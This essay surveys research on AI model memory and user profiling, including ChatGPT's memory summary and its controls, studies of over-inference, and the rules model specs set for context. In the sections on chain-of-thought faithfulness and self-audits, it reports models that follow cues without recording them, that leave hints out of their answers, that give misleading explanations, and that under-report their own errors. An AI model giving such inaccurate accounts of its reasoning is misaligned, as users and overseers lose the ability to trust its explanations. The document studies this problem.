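The musicians in Hu and colleagues' study were practising composers who had two weeks to learn each version and were working on projects they cared about. Most people who ask an assistant for a recipe won't inspect its reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) recruited 16 regular chatbot users, 11 of whom rarely or never read the reasoning that some models display. When they could edit this reasoning as text, only four added their own experiences or opinions, and one user said, "I don't know where to start."

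The same people did better with a version that arranged the reasoning as a tree and asked them questions where their input mattered. All of them responded, and on average they rated their control 5.75 out of 7, compared with 4.19 for the plain text. They still made few edits without a prompt, and one participant said that too many questions made the model seem less competent.

Microsoft researchers found a similar pattern with spreadsheets in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026). In their study, 24 people used an AI agent that asked questions and then proposed a plan before doing any work. Only ten changed the first proposal, whether directly or by chat, and only two edited the plan directly. Yet 14 spoke well of being able to edit it. Participants answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but the finished spreadsheets were much like those they made with an agent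 that started work immediately.

People may reasonably value a control they seldom use, so the edit function was not necessarily just for show. Several users of *CogInstrument* (2026), which displays a model's reasoning as an editable graph, used the graph mainly to check that the model was still on track. They reported a stronger sense of control, along with more mental effort. Checking is useful even when it leads to no edit, but only if people would notice a mistake. Kumar and colleagues are unsure that they would, and suggest that people may have trusted the agent's plan too readily. People can also feel more in control while the results stay the same, which is a reason for caution about the musicians' ratings too.

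AI can also help with the editing. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) let people rewrite the rules behind predictions such as house prices. In a preliminary study, participants had ideas about which factors mattered but struggled to choose the cut-off values. The researchers then built a tool that could adjust the values and suggest changes to the rules. In a study of 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the system better than those who could only read them, and the tool reduced the number of edits and the time they took. However, the system now has to interpret the correction as well as the original request.

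### What carries over to an assistant

An assistant's interpretation of a user's preferences is often easier to judge than a musical plan. Anyone can tell whether "you prefer short answers" is true of them without specialist knowledge, such as what a suspension is in music. If an assistant shows the user such a statement, it makes sense to let the user edit it and to base the next answer on the edited version.

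The experiment provides much less evidence about whether the correction would last. The student changed how the tool interpreted one request, and Hu and colleagues don't report whether it would have treated "unstable" differently in her next piece. An inferred profile or ChatGPT's editable memory summary affects many requests, so a correction to either has to work in situations the user didn't have in mind when making it.

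GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer one might keep a 7/8 rhythm the first time someone asks, which would make some of these edits unnecessary. But better models won't remove the ambiguity in users' requests. When Wu and colleagues asked people to plan music about a plum blossom, most wanted to express resilience. Some chose slow music because they thought of inner calm, and others chose strong music because they thought of surviving harsh conditions. A model can't determine from the word "resilient" alone which of these a user means.

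Asking a question is probably the most practical way to find out what a user wants, since people answer questions far more often than they edit plans. The tool could have asked the student whether the phrase should sound calm or unsettled at the end, and she could have answered without any technical vocabulary. But the system chooses the questions, and if it never asks about rhythm, it will still change the songwriter's seven beats to four.

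## ChatGPT's memory summary and sources

ChatGPT's memory feature carries facts and preferences from one chat into others, so one misreading can affect the answers a user gets for months. Users can see and correct part of what ChatGPT has concluded about them. OpenAI has rebuilt the feature twice since launching it in 2024, each time changing what users could see.

Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes how its writer once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the writer doesn't care for them. That may be true, but someone who had eaten lentils all week might have made the same request.

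### From a list to a summary

The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, was a list of "saved memories". During a chat, ChatGPT could use an internal tool named "bio" to add, change or delete an entry, usually a single sentence about the user. Users could read the list and delete entries. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who leads personalisation work at OpenAI, told Axios that this version was like a personalised notebook.

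OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the current system, explains that ChatGPT forgot anything it hadn't added to its saved list of memories, and that old entries became outdated. In April 2025 the company therefore added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that combines information from past chats into an overall picture of the user. At first, only paying customers had it. Users could still read the saved list, but the settings for chat history offered little more than an on/off switch. The programmer Simon Willison called the result a "dossier" in the title of his blog post *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025).

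In June 2026 OpenAI introduced a much stronger version of dreaming that works without the saved list. It writes a prose profile, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. The profile updates automatically as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026."

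Users can see this profile, which shows what ChatGPT has concluded about them, on a page called the memory summary. A feature called Sources appears below some answers and lists material that ChatGPT drew on, such as a past chat, a saved memory or a connected email. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that OpenAI had released Sources slightly earlier, alongside the model GPT-5.5 Instant.

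The memory summary and Sources are both incomplete. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes the summary as a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from material that ChatGPT doesn't display item by item. OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable", but it seems likely to include conclusions that users would find intrusive, which they might especially want to contest. OpenAI also warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a response.

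Whether users can see more than before depends on which year is used for comparison. In 2024, the list held nearly everything ChatGPT carried between chats, apart from instructions users had written themselves. By 2025, chat history was also shaping answers, but the list didn't cover it. The 2026 summary gives users a view of that hidden part, but they can no longer review the whole profile entry by entry.

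### What ChatGPT put on the list

ChatGPT wrote most of the saved list, so it was less like a notebook than the comparison implies. Dash, Wu and colleagues analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 regular users, mostly in the United States and Europe, in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026). The users had obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them. The researchers found the entries by searching for the bio tool, so their results describe the saved-memories list and not the profile that dreaming writes.

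Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT created the rest without a detected request. Searching for set phrases will miss some requests, especially since 30 of the 65 participants with any entries wrote mainly in languages other than English. But it would have to miss a great many for requests to account for most entries. Only 25 participants asked for a memory update, although everyone in the study had at least 100 conversations and asking takes one sentence.

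Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the entries and found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and psychological information in 52%. Of the psychological entries, 73% (about 38% of all entries) recorded desires, a category that includes preferences and goals. Another 14% recorded emotions, such as a note that a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family.

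About 7% of all entries contained data that the GDPR specially protects, most often about health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't record sensitive information unless the user asks. The figures on personal data are approximate, since GPT-4o's labels matched human annotators' labels only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries. Agreement was 93% for the psychological categories.

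The paper's finding that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what the user said is based on word overlap. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, so an entry that repeated an old mistake could score well. The figure fell to 63% when the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, and to 47% when they used only the message that prompted the entry. Word overlap is also weak evidence that ChatGPT understood the request. The entry "User dislikes lentils" shares its key word with a request for "a meal plan without lentils", but the user may have another reason for avoiding them.

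A second, more informative test used GPT-4o to rate whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user had written "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o rated that entry as weakly supported, though most people would probably make the same guess. Some entries with low ratings came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see, so they may have been correct. The study didn't ask participants whether they agreed with their entries, but other researchers have asked users this.

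Dreaming can use chats from which the bio tool saved nothing. In this dataset, only about 9% of messages led to an entry. Dash and colleagues built imitations of ChatGPT's memory that write an entry for every message, and tested them on about 13,600 messages, most of which had led to no entry. Between 32% and 35% of the resulting entries contained sensitive information, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own entries. These figures only roughly indicate what dreaming might collect, because the researchers had first removed about 8,000 messages in which GPT-4o found nothing sensitive, and dreaming doesn't write an entry for every message.

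The researchers also built a tool, Attribution Shield, that rewords a message before the user sends it. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, at least 94% of the reworded versions revealed less about the user. Rewording may protect privacy, but in Huang and Grote's terms it is closer to recourse than to contestation, because the user has to speak differently to keep the system from drawing a conclusion.

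### What each control does

The effects below are those that OpenAI gave on its help page in autumn 2026. The controls vary by plan and region.

| Control | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the summary | Changes what the summary says about the user | The chats and files behind the old version |
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The information's original source |
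| Mark a source as not relevant | Registers that the source didn't suit the answer | The source |
| Delete a chat | Removes that conversation | Any separate saved memory that came from it |
| Delete a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using that entry in future | Mentions in past chats; possibly a log, for up to 30 days |
| Return to saved memories | Brings back the older system with its explicit list | Chat history |
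| Temporary chat | Creates and updates no memories | Existing memories, which the chat may use |
| Turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Turn off memory | Stops ordinary personalisation from memory | Past chats; limited safety uses of context |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information shown in the summary and turns memory off | Past chats |

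Correcting the summary is the closest equivalent to the musicians' editing. A user can highlight and rewrite a passage, or type a correction into a box, and can therefore supply an interpretation that ChatGPT hadn't generated. The correction may not last, because information from chat history can change as ChatGPT updates what it treats as useful. OpenAI doesn't say whether a user's correction takes priority over old chats when that happens.

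Choosing "Don't mention this again" could make a misreading harder to notice. All Things How's *ChatGPT's New 'Dreaming' Memory* (2026) explains that ChatGPT will then avoid raising the detail unless the user explicitly asks about it. OpenAI describes the effect as fewer references to the information, but doesn't promise that ChatGPT will never act on it. If ChatGPT stopped writing "since you don't like lentils" but kept leaving them out, the user would lose the clue that it had misread their preferences.

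Marking a source as not relevant is the option OpenAI explains least. OpenAI doesn't say whether the mark affects later answers or changes the profile. Nothing in its description indicates that rejecting the March chat as a source also rejects the conclusion ChatGPT drew from it.

Returning to saved memories only moves the user between two systems, as Arize, a company that sells AI monitoring software, points out. It doesn't restore an earlier version of the profile, although the older system does let users restore their saved list to an earlier date. Past chats stay in the account when a user turns memory off, so ChatGPT can learn from them again if the user turns memory back on.

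Temporary chats used to ignore memory. Users can now choose, when starting one, whether it may use their existing memories and custom instructions (standing directions they write for ChatGPT). An option called "Unpersonalized" excludes both. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and ChatGPT may use it for personalisation.

### Getting rid of the lentils

Suppose a woman who likes lentils asked ChatGPT for a lentil-free meal plan in March because her brother, who can't stand them, was coming to stay. ChatGPT wrongly inferred that she dislikes lentils, and the mistake is now in the March chat, in a saved memory that reads "User dislikes lentils", and in a line of the memory summary.

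She first opens the summary and chooses "Don't mention this again", which deletes neither the chat nor the saved memory. She then finds and deletes the March chat, losing the meal plan, but ChatGPT can still use the saved memory because it is stored separately. If she had deleted only the saved memory, ChatGPT could have drawn the same conclusion from the chat again.

To remove the information completely, she has to delete the saved memory and the chat it came from, then clear it from everywhere else it appears, which OpenAI lists as the summary, other chats, archived chats, files in her library and connected apps. By June, that may include a dozen chats in which ChatGPT suggested a recipe "without lentils, as you prefer", and a shopping list in her email. Even after she has found them all, the deletions may not take effect immediately.

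Deletion is also a poor remedy for this mistake because it removes the evidence for the wrong reading without supplying any for the right one. ChatGPT's responses will again rest on general assumptions about vegetarians. She would do better to write in the summary, "I like lentils. The March plan was for my brother." This explains the old chat and lets her keep her meal plan. She should still correct or delete the saved memory, which contradicts this note. She could also put the note in her custom instructions, since OpenAI treats these as direct guidance. Deleting everything makes more sense for a fact that is true but private, such as an illness.

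Checking that the correction worked is harder. If lentils no longer appear in the summary, ChatGPT may have dropped the idea, or the summary may just omit it. She can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer comes from the system she is trying to check.

Temporary chats offer a better test, similar to the sandboxing that Alfrink and colleagues recommend. She could request vegetarian meal plans in several temporary chats that use her memories and in several unpersonalised ones, without adding anything to her profile. If 60% of the unpersonalised plans include lentils, five personalised plans in a row would all omit them by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so that result would give her good reason to think that ChatGPT was still avoiding them. She would also need to keep her custom instructions out of the comparison, since they could cause a difference. Hardly anyone will run a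 test this laborious for a minor food preference.

### Better memory, fewer records

OpenAI argues for automatic synthesis on the grounds that people shouldn't have to manage a list. Dash and colleagues' results partly support this, because a memory that saved only what users told it to save would have recorded almost nothing about most of their participants. Outdated entries are also misreadings. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for takeaway food that is still open and gets restaurants in Singapore, because ChatGPT treats a past trip there as ongoing. Dreaming can fix that error for people who never open the settings, which an editing page can't do.

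In OpenAI's own evaluations, the success rate for recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% with the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new one, The Decoder reports. It also reports that the rate for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the 2025 figure as 55.3%. On questions whose correct answer changes over time, the rate rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

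These tests mostly measure how well ChatGPT uses a preference once it has one. In OpenAI's example, a user has said "I'm vegetarian", and the evaluation checks whether the suggested meals are vegetarian. This is worth measuring, but a system could improve at it while also acting more consistently on preferences it had wrongly inferred, without the scores showing it. A fuller evaluation would include requests like the one for a lentil-free meal plan and penalise ChatGPT for treating them as lasting dislikes.

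The preference score also bears on whether corrections persist, because OpenAI counts instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" as preferences ChatGPT should follow. The new system scored 71.3%, so it still fails in nearly three out of ten test cases. OpenAI doesn't score such instructions separately, so ChatGPT may follow them more or less often than that.

Some users relied on the old list because it was explicit. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user describes using the list as a "lightweight configuration layer" and calls the change really disruptive. The list was a main reason this user stayed with ChatGPT instead of moving to a competitor such as Claude. Someone who has written twenty rules for how ChatGPT should answer wants them all to stay unchanged, so a profile that rewrites itself is a bad place to keep them.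 Similarly, in the *TellOnce* experiments with coding agents, explicit rules with automatic checks made corrections stick far better than a memory tool did.

Outsiders can also examine a list of memories. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory because each entry was a separate record, and the exported data linked it to the message that prompted it. A sentence in the new profile, by contrast, may combine thirty chats. The Sources feature links an answer to some of the material behind it, but a user who wants to know why the profile calls her a fussy eater needs the history of that sentence.

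ChatGPT sometimes shows its interpretation in the answer itself, where users are more likely to see it. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and ChatGPT begins by listing the constraints it will apply, including a need for strong air conditioning. It later recommends restaurants with reservations over hawker centres (large halls of food stalls), on the grounds that the user dislikes cramped seating when alone. A user who doesn't mind cramped seating can correct this immediately.

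This only works when ChatGPT mentions the preference. Memory can also shape ChatGPT's web searches, for instance by adding a dietary preference to a search for restaurants. The user then sees a normal list of restaurants and can't tell which ones the search left out.

OpenAI cut the computing power needed to serve dreaming to free users by a factor of about five, and began extending it to them in the weeks after the launch. Users who prefer the saved list have to find the option in the settings, if it is available to them. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, by contrast, the improved memory is off until an administrator makes it available, and staff can then choose whether to use it.

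### Memory in Claude and Gemini

Anthropic and Google have also added memory to their assistants, and Google introduced temporary chats for Gemini in 2025. Anthropic also has a process called dreaming. According to Arize, it preserves the memories it started from and writes its conclusions separately, while OpenAI's version rewrites the memory in place. Glasp reports that Anthropic's conclusions go into files that people can read and audit.

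The comparison seems to concern tools for companies that build AI agents, so it doesn't show that Claude users can trace a misreading more easily than ChatGPT users can. But it does suggest that a system can synthesize memories automatically and still keep a detailed record. If the earlier memories are kept, a user can compare them with the new version, find where a dinner for a visiting brother was misread as a dislike of lentils, and undo the change.

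## Studies of whether an assistant's picture of its user is accurate and wanted

ChatGPT's memory summary shows users what the assistant has concluded about them, but a line in such a profile can cause three kinds of problem. If a carpenter's profile includes the line "prefers short answers", it may be false, because he reads long answers in full. It may be true but not the reason he gets short answers. For example, the assistant may have simplified an answer about pensions because it assumed that a carpenter wouldn't follow the details. Or the line may be true, but the assistant may have applied it where he didn't want it to, such as by leaving out the carbon monoxide warning when telling him where to put a generator.

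The carpenter can spot a false line by reading it. The other two problems are harder to notice, because the profile looks correct.

### How much models make up

In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how often models make claims about a user without evidence. They assembled profiles of 150 fictional people with 15 attributes each, but told the models only three facts about each one. One person was a software engineer in Seattle who had gone rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over his coffee. Twelve models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home.

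Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four categories. Grounded claims repeat what the person said, and reasonable claims are one common-sense step away from it. Stereotyped claims are inferred from a group the person belongs to, and fabricated claims have no basis. The over-inference rate, which is the share of claims in the last two categories, averaged 41.6% and ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A human labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inferred.

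The rate counts any inference that lacks evidence, so guessing that the engineer has a modern flat is over-inference even if he does have one. Some of the tasks also invite guesses. The rate was 58% for describing a home but 27% for choosing a gift, and a letter of recommendation is expected to mention achievements. When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts and give reasons, the judge found at most 4.6% of any model's inferences incorrect. Models therefore seem able to be careful about what they know of a person, but often aren't when writing something else.

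Sun and colleagues also had each model audit its own answers. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as over-inferred, compared with the judge's 49%. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its own claims that way, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less over-inference tended to have more of it (rank correlation −0.60). With so few models, the uncertainty interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Either way, a low self-reported rate is not a reason to trust one model over another.

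Self-audits were more useful for comparing answers from a single model. When one answer had more over-inference than the model's median answer and another had less, the audit ranked the two correctly 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. An assistant could use such audits to choose which of its conclusions to check with the user, but not to certify its own profile of the user.

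In a small pilot, the models also updated stored profiles of two of the fictional people over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from about 19 inferred traits to 125, and it dropped only 0.4% of them per round. Sun and colleagues warn that their prompt encouraged this by instructing models not to remove earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. That could explain why the profiles grew, but not why models kept entries that a later message seemed to contradict. For example, GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because of a contradiction.

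### What people think of inferences from their own chats

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States uploaded their chat histories to a research tool. The tool inferred traits and habits from the chats and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated about 12 inferences each, 215 in total. They picked half of these themselves, and the tool added others that it classified as especially sensitive. Participants judged 77% of the 215 inferences accurate.

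This is compatible with the high rates that Sun and colleagues found. Their tool used long histories rather than three facts, and it had to draw conclusions from evidence rather than write a dating profile. Participants also rated whether an inference was true, and an unsupported guess can be true. However, the researchers built the tool, so the result doesn't measure how accurate ChatGPT's own profiles are.

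Several of the errors occurred because the tool treated everything in a chat as a statement about the user. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool took a detail in it as a fact about the participant. Another had brainstormed for a course, and the tool concluded that the participant was interested in acting. The tool made the same mistake with the woman who asked for a lentil-free meal plan because her brother was visiting.

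Participants didn't always want the system to know things about them, even when it was right. Of the 166 inferences they judged accurate, they considered 23 not useful for the system to know, and 15 made them uncomfortable. Those 15 included details about unpublished research and about legal records related to gender identity. Another 22 inferences were inaccurate and also made participants uncomfortable. Participants were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising, with an average comfort rating of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for inferences that were neither.

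The controls people wanted depended on what was wrong. One participant wanted to reply that the tool was mistaken, because it had inferred a habit from a single request. Others accepted accurate inferences as long as they could restrict who used them. Average comfort was 3.8 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.6 when advertisers used it, and 2.3 when other companies' tools used it to act on the user's behalf. Some participants also wanted inferences from a task to expire when the task was over. These averages are rough because the study had only 18 participants, most of them daily users of AI, but the range of requests suggests that users need more than a delete button.

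### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

Finding out whether a line in the profile shaped an answer requires testing how the assistant behaves. Researchers commonly ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, and see whether the answer moves towards the hint. If it does, they check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Reasoning that leaves it out is an incomplete account of what shaped the answer.

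Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, applied this method to users' preferences. One of their questions was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the cue indicated whether the user was liberal or conservative. The cue was in the user's message or came from a tool, as when an assistant looks up someone's notes. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue.

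They looked for more than a mention of the preference. The reasoning had to record a decision to tailor the answer to it. Their main measure is:

U = F × (1 − V)

Here F is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, V is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision to follow it, and U is the share of all answers that follow the preference with no such record. If half of all answers follow the preference and 60% of those have such a record, U is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

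All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and also less often when they had to infer the preference. When both conditions applied, DeepSeek V4 Pro followed the preference without recording it in about a quarter of cases. This is worrying for assistants with memory, which may look up old chats and infer from them what a user wants.

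Asking models for better records didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told them to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source, the gap between the records for tools and those for user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the records for user messages got worse.

The experiment doesn't show that models were hiding anything, or that each answer would have been different without the cue. The results also depend on what an AI judge counted as a record. A second judge found more records for every model, but the main pattern was the same.

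Even when a model's reasoning is complete, the answer shown to the user may omit part of it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase, and some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes. But the gap is large enough that users can't assume an answer includes everything in the reasoning.

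Outsiders can find an unstated influence by changing one detail and keeping everything else the same. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that does this automatically. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed 2,500 loan applications in versions that differed in the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change reversed the decision, its explanation cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it treated the same level of debt as a serious concern in one version and acceptable in the other.

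The carpenter could check whether his occupation has an influence by comparing chats that use it with chats that don't, much as the woman could do for lentils. He would need several of each because a model's explanations can vary from one run to the next, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

### Preferences that are true, used and unwanted

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, but it received nine memories about the participant for only one of them. Participants chose which answer they would rather get and didn't have to judge whether the memories were accurate.

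| Instruction to the model | Preferred memory | Preferred no memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant (the ordinary instruction) | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The difference under the ordinary instruction could easily be due to chance, since the whole study had only 821 usable judgments. It is better evidence that memory brought no clear benefit than that it did harm. The average also hides differences between models, and the same facts about a person can evidently improve one assistant's answers and worsen another's. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred answers that used memory by 48.1% to 36.5% when Claude Opus 5 wrote them, but preferred answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7% when Gemini 3.1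 Pro did.

These figures don't describe everyday use, because the researchers chose the questions for which memory made the most difference. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Participants also tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more headings, so they weren't reacting only to the use of memory.

AI judges chose answers written with memory more often than people did. Among pairs where participants strongly preferred one answer, they chose the one written with memory 45% of the time, while GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge to improve an assistant could make it more personalized than its users want.

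Some evidence supports giving assistants memory. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants used AI models for five days and found them less creepy when the models drew on summaries of earlier conversations. People may get used to an assistant that remembers them, which a comparison of single answers wouldn't detect.

The carpenter's missing warning illustrates a more serious problem, because he may never learn that he has a reason to object. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had five models answer 100 everyday questions for which the user needed to know something they hadn't asked about. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" to memory made every model omit critical information more often. The omission rate rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Depending on the model, 78% to 96% of the answers with omissions gave no sign that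 anything was missing.

Inferred traits had a smaller effect. When a user said in one chat that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms, the models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out critical information more often on unrelated topics, although for most of them, part of the increase may have come simply from there being an earlier chat.

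AI models wrote and checked Cahyono's questions, and no subject experts reviewed them. When another model played the user, the preference for short answers alone didn't lead it to make detectably worse plans, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would be harmed. It does show that someone's true preference can be a bad guide to what they need to hear. A short answer can still include the warning. With the same line in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite once told the user in a 23-word answer to keep a generator at least 20 feet from the house.

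### Which control fixes which problem

| What is wrong with "prefers short answers" | How the carpenter could find out | What would help | What wouldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is false | Read the line and the chats behind it | Correct or withdraw it | Restrict who can use it |
| It is true, but his occupation shortened the answer | Compare answers with and without each detail | Stop the assistant using his occupation this way | Correct or delete the line |
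| It is true and shortened the answer, but he wanted the detail | See a note that the assistant shortened the answer | Limit the line to certain topics, or let it expire | Correct the line, which is already right |

A false line in the carpenter's profile is the easiest problem to fix, provided the assistant acts on the corrected version. If the assistant is instead using something outside the profile, such as an assumption about carpenters learned in training, he may have nothing to edit. He could write "don't simplify because of my job", but he would first have to suspect that the assistant was doing so. Fixing the assumption for everyone is up to the developer, perhaps after an audit like the one by Arcuschin and colleagues.

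When an assistant uses a preference where it isn't wanted, the user needs a way to limit where it applies. In an example from *Memadapter* (2026), an assistant remembers that its user is a cardiologist. The assistant can reasonably use technical language when explaining a new guideline, but the user's profession shouldn't affect which treatment it recommends for a patient. In a case from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), a model mentioned the user's background as a retired police officer when answering a basic finance question. Deleting the occupation would prevent both mistakes, but the cardiologist would also lose the technical explanations. The carpenter could instead write "keep it short, except on safety and money" in ChatGPT's custom instructions.

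### When an imperfect account is good enough

An incomplete profile may still be better than none, since people can't correct what they can't see. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide some support for this by asking whether models' explanations help others predict what the models will do. In one task, a model said whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the benefit as:

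gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation, and A₁ is the accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because they remove a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%.

The explanations contained real information, but between 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, though someone who had believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car continue.

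For a profile, the argument works best when a line is false. A carpenter who likes long answers can tell that "prefers short answers" is wrong without understanding the assistant. The argument works badly when the profile omits the real influence, because a true line can then divert suspicion. If the carpenter does prefer short answers, he may accept that as the reason his pension advice was thin and never wonder whether his occupation affected it. A notice that the profile is incomplete would at least give him a reason to keep looking.

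When an assistant applies a user's true preference where the user doesn't want it, the user can object only if the answer shows that it did so. Cahyono tested an instruction telling models not to leave out important information when simplifying, and to say in one line if they had left out details. The models still left out most of the information they had omitted without the instruction, but the share of answers that omitted something critical without saying so fell to between 2% and 8%. A carpenter who reads "I've left out some safety details" can ask for them before he starts the generator.

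## Default rules in OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution

An AI assistant has no memory of a new user, so its interpretation of that user's requests depends on defaults the developer chose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude contain general rules for how the companies' models should interpret requests.

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. The current version is from October 29, 2026. Anthropic published the equivalent for its Claude models, called a constitution, on January 22, 2026, and uses it in training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals.

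### OpenAI's order of authority

The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the previous autumn's version:

- Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can change them in a conversation. Most are prohibitions.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, but can differ between products or between adults and teenagers.
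- Developer instructions come from businesses that build products on OpenAI's models.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and a hint is enough to override them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

The most important distinction for users is whether they have to override a default explicitly. They do if it has user-level authority, but context, background knowledge or the user's history can implicitly override a default that is only a guideline. For example, asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

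Objectivity is one of the stronger defaults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that a user can ask the model to argue from a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear. OpenAI has made a related commitment that personalisation across ChatGPT should never override anything above the guideline level. If OpenAI keeps to this, an inferred profile can change an answer's length or tone but can't make it partisan.

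The Model Spec's order of authority is much better at settling conflicts between people than conflicts between one person's own instructions. When two instructions at the same level of authority contradict each other, the later one replaces the earlier one. Applied mechanically, this rule would let the novelist's late-night plea for kindness cancel her January request for bluntness. But the Spec also requires models to follow the spirit of an instruction, and the spirit of her January request was that later pleas shouldn't count.

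### Memory, and what someone "really" wants

The October update added a section on context, which covers memories, earlier chats and files. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the update, describes several of its principles. The model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and an inferred preference should never override an explicit instruction at the same or a higher level. If ChatGPT had followed the first principle, the woman who asked for one lentil-free meal plan would have had nothing to correct.

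The model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when acting on it would have serious consequences. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays bills automatically stops to check when a payee's bank details have changed. Otherwise, according to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should work what it remembers into its answer silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but it also hides the model's interpretation of users' preferences from the people who might object to it.

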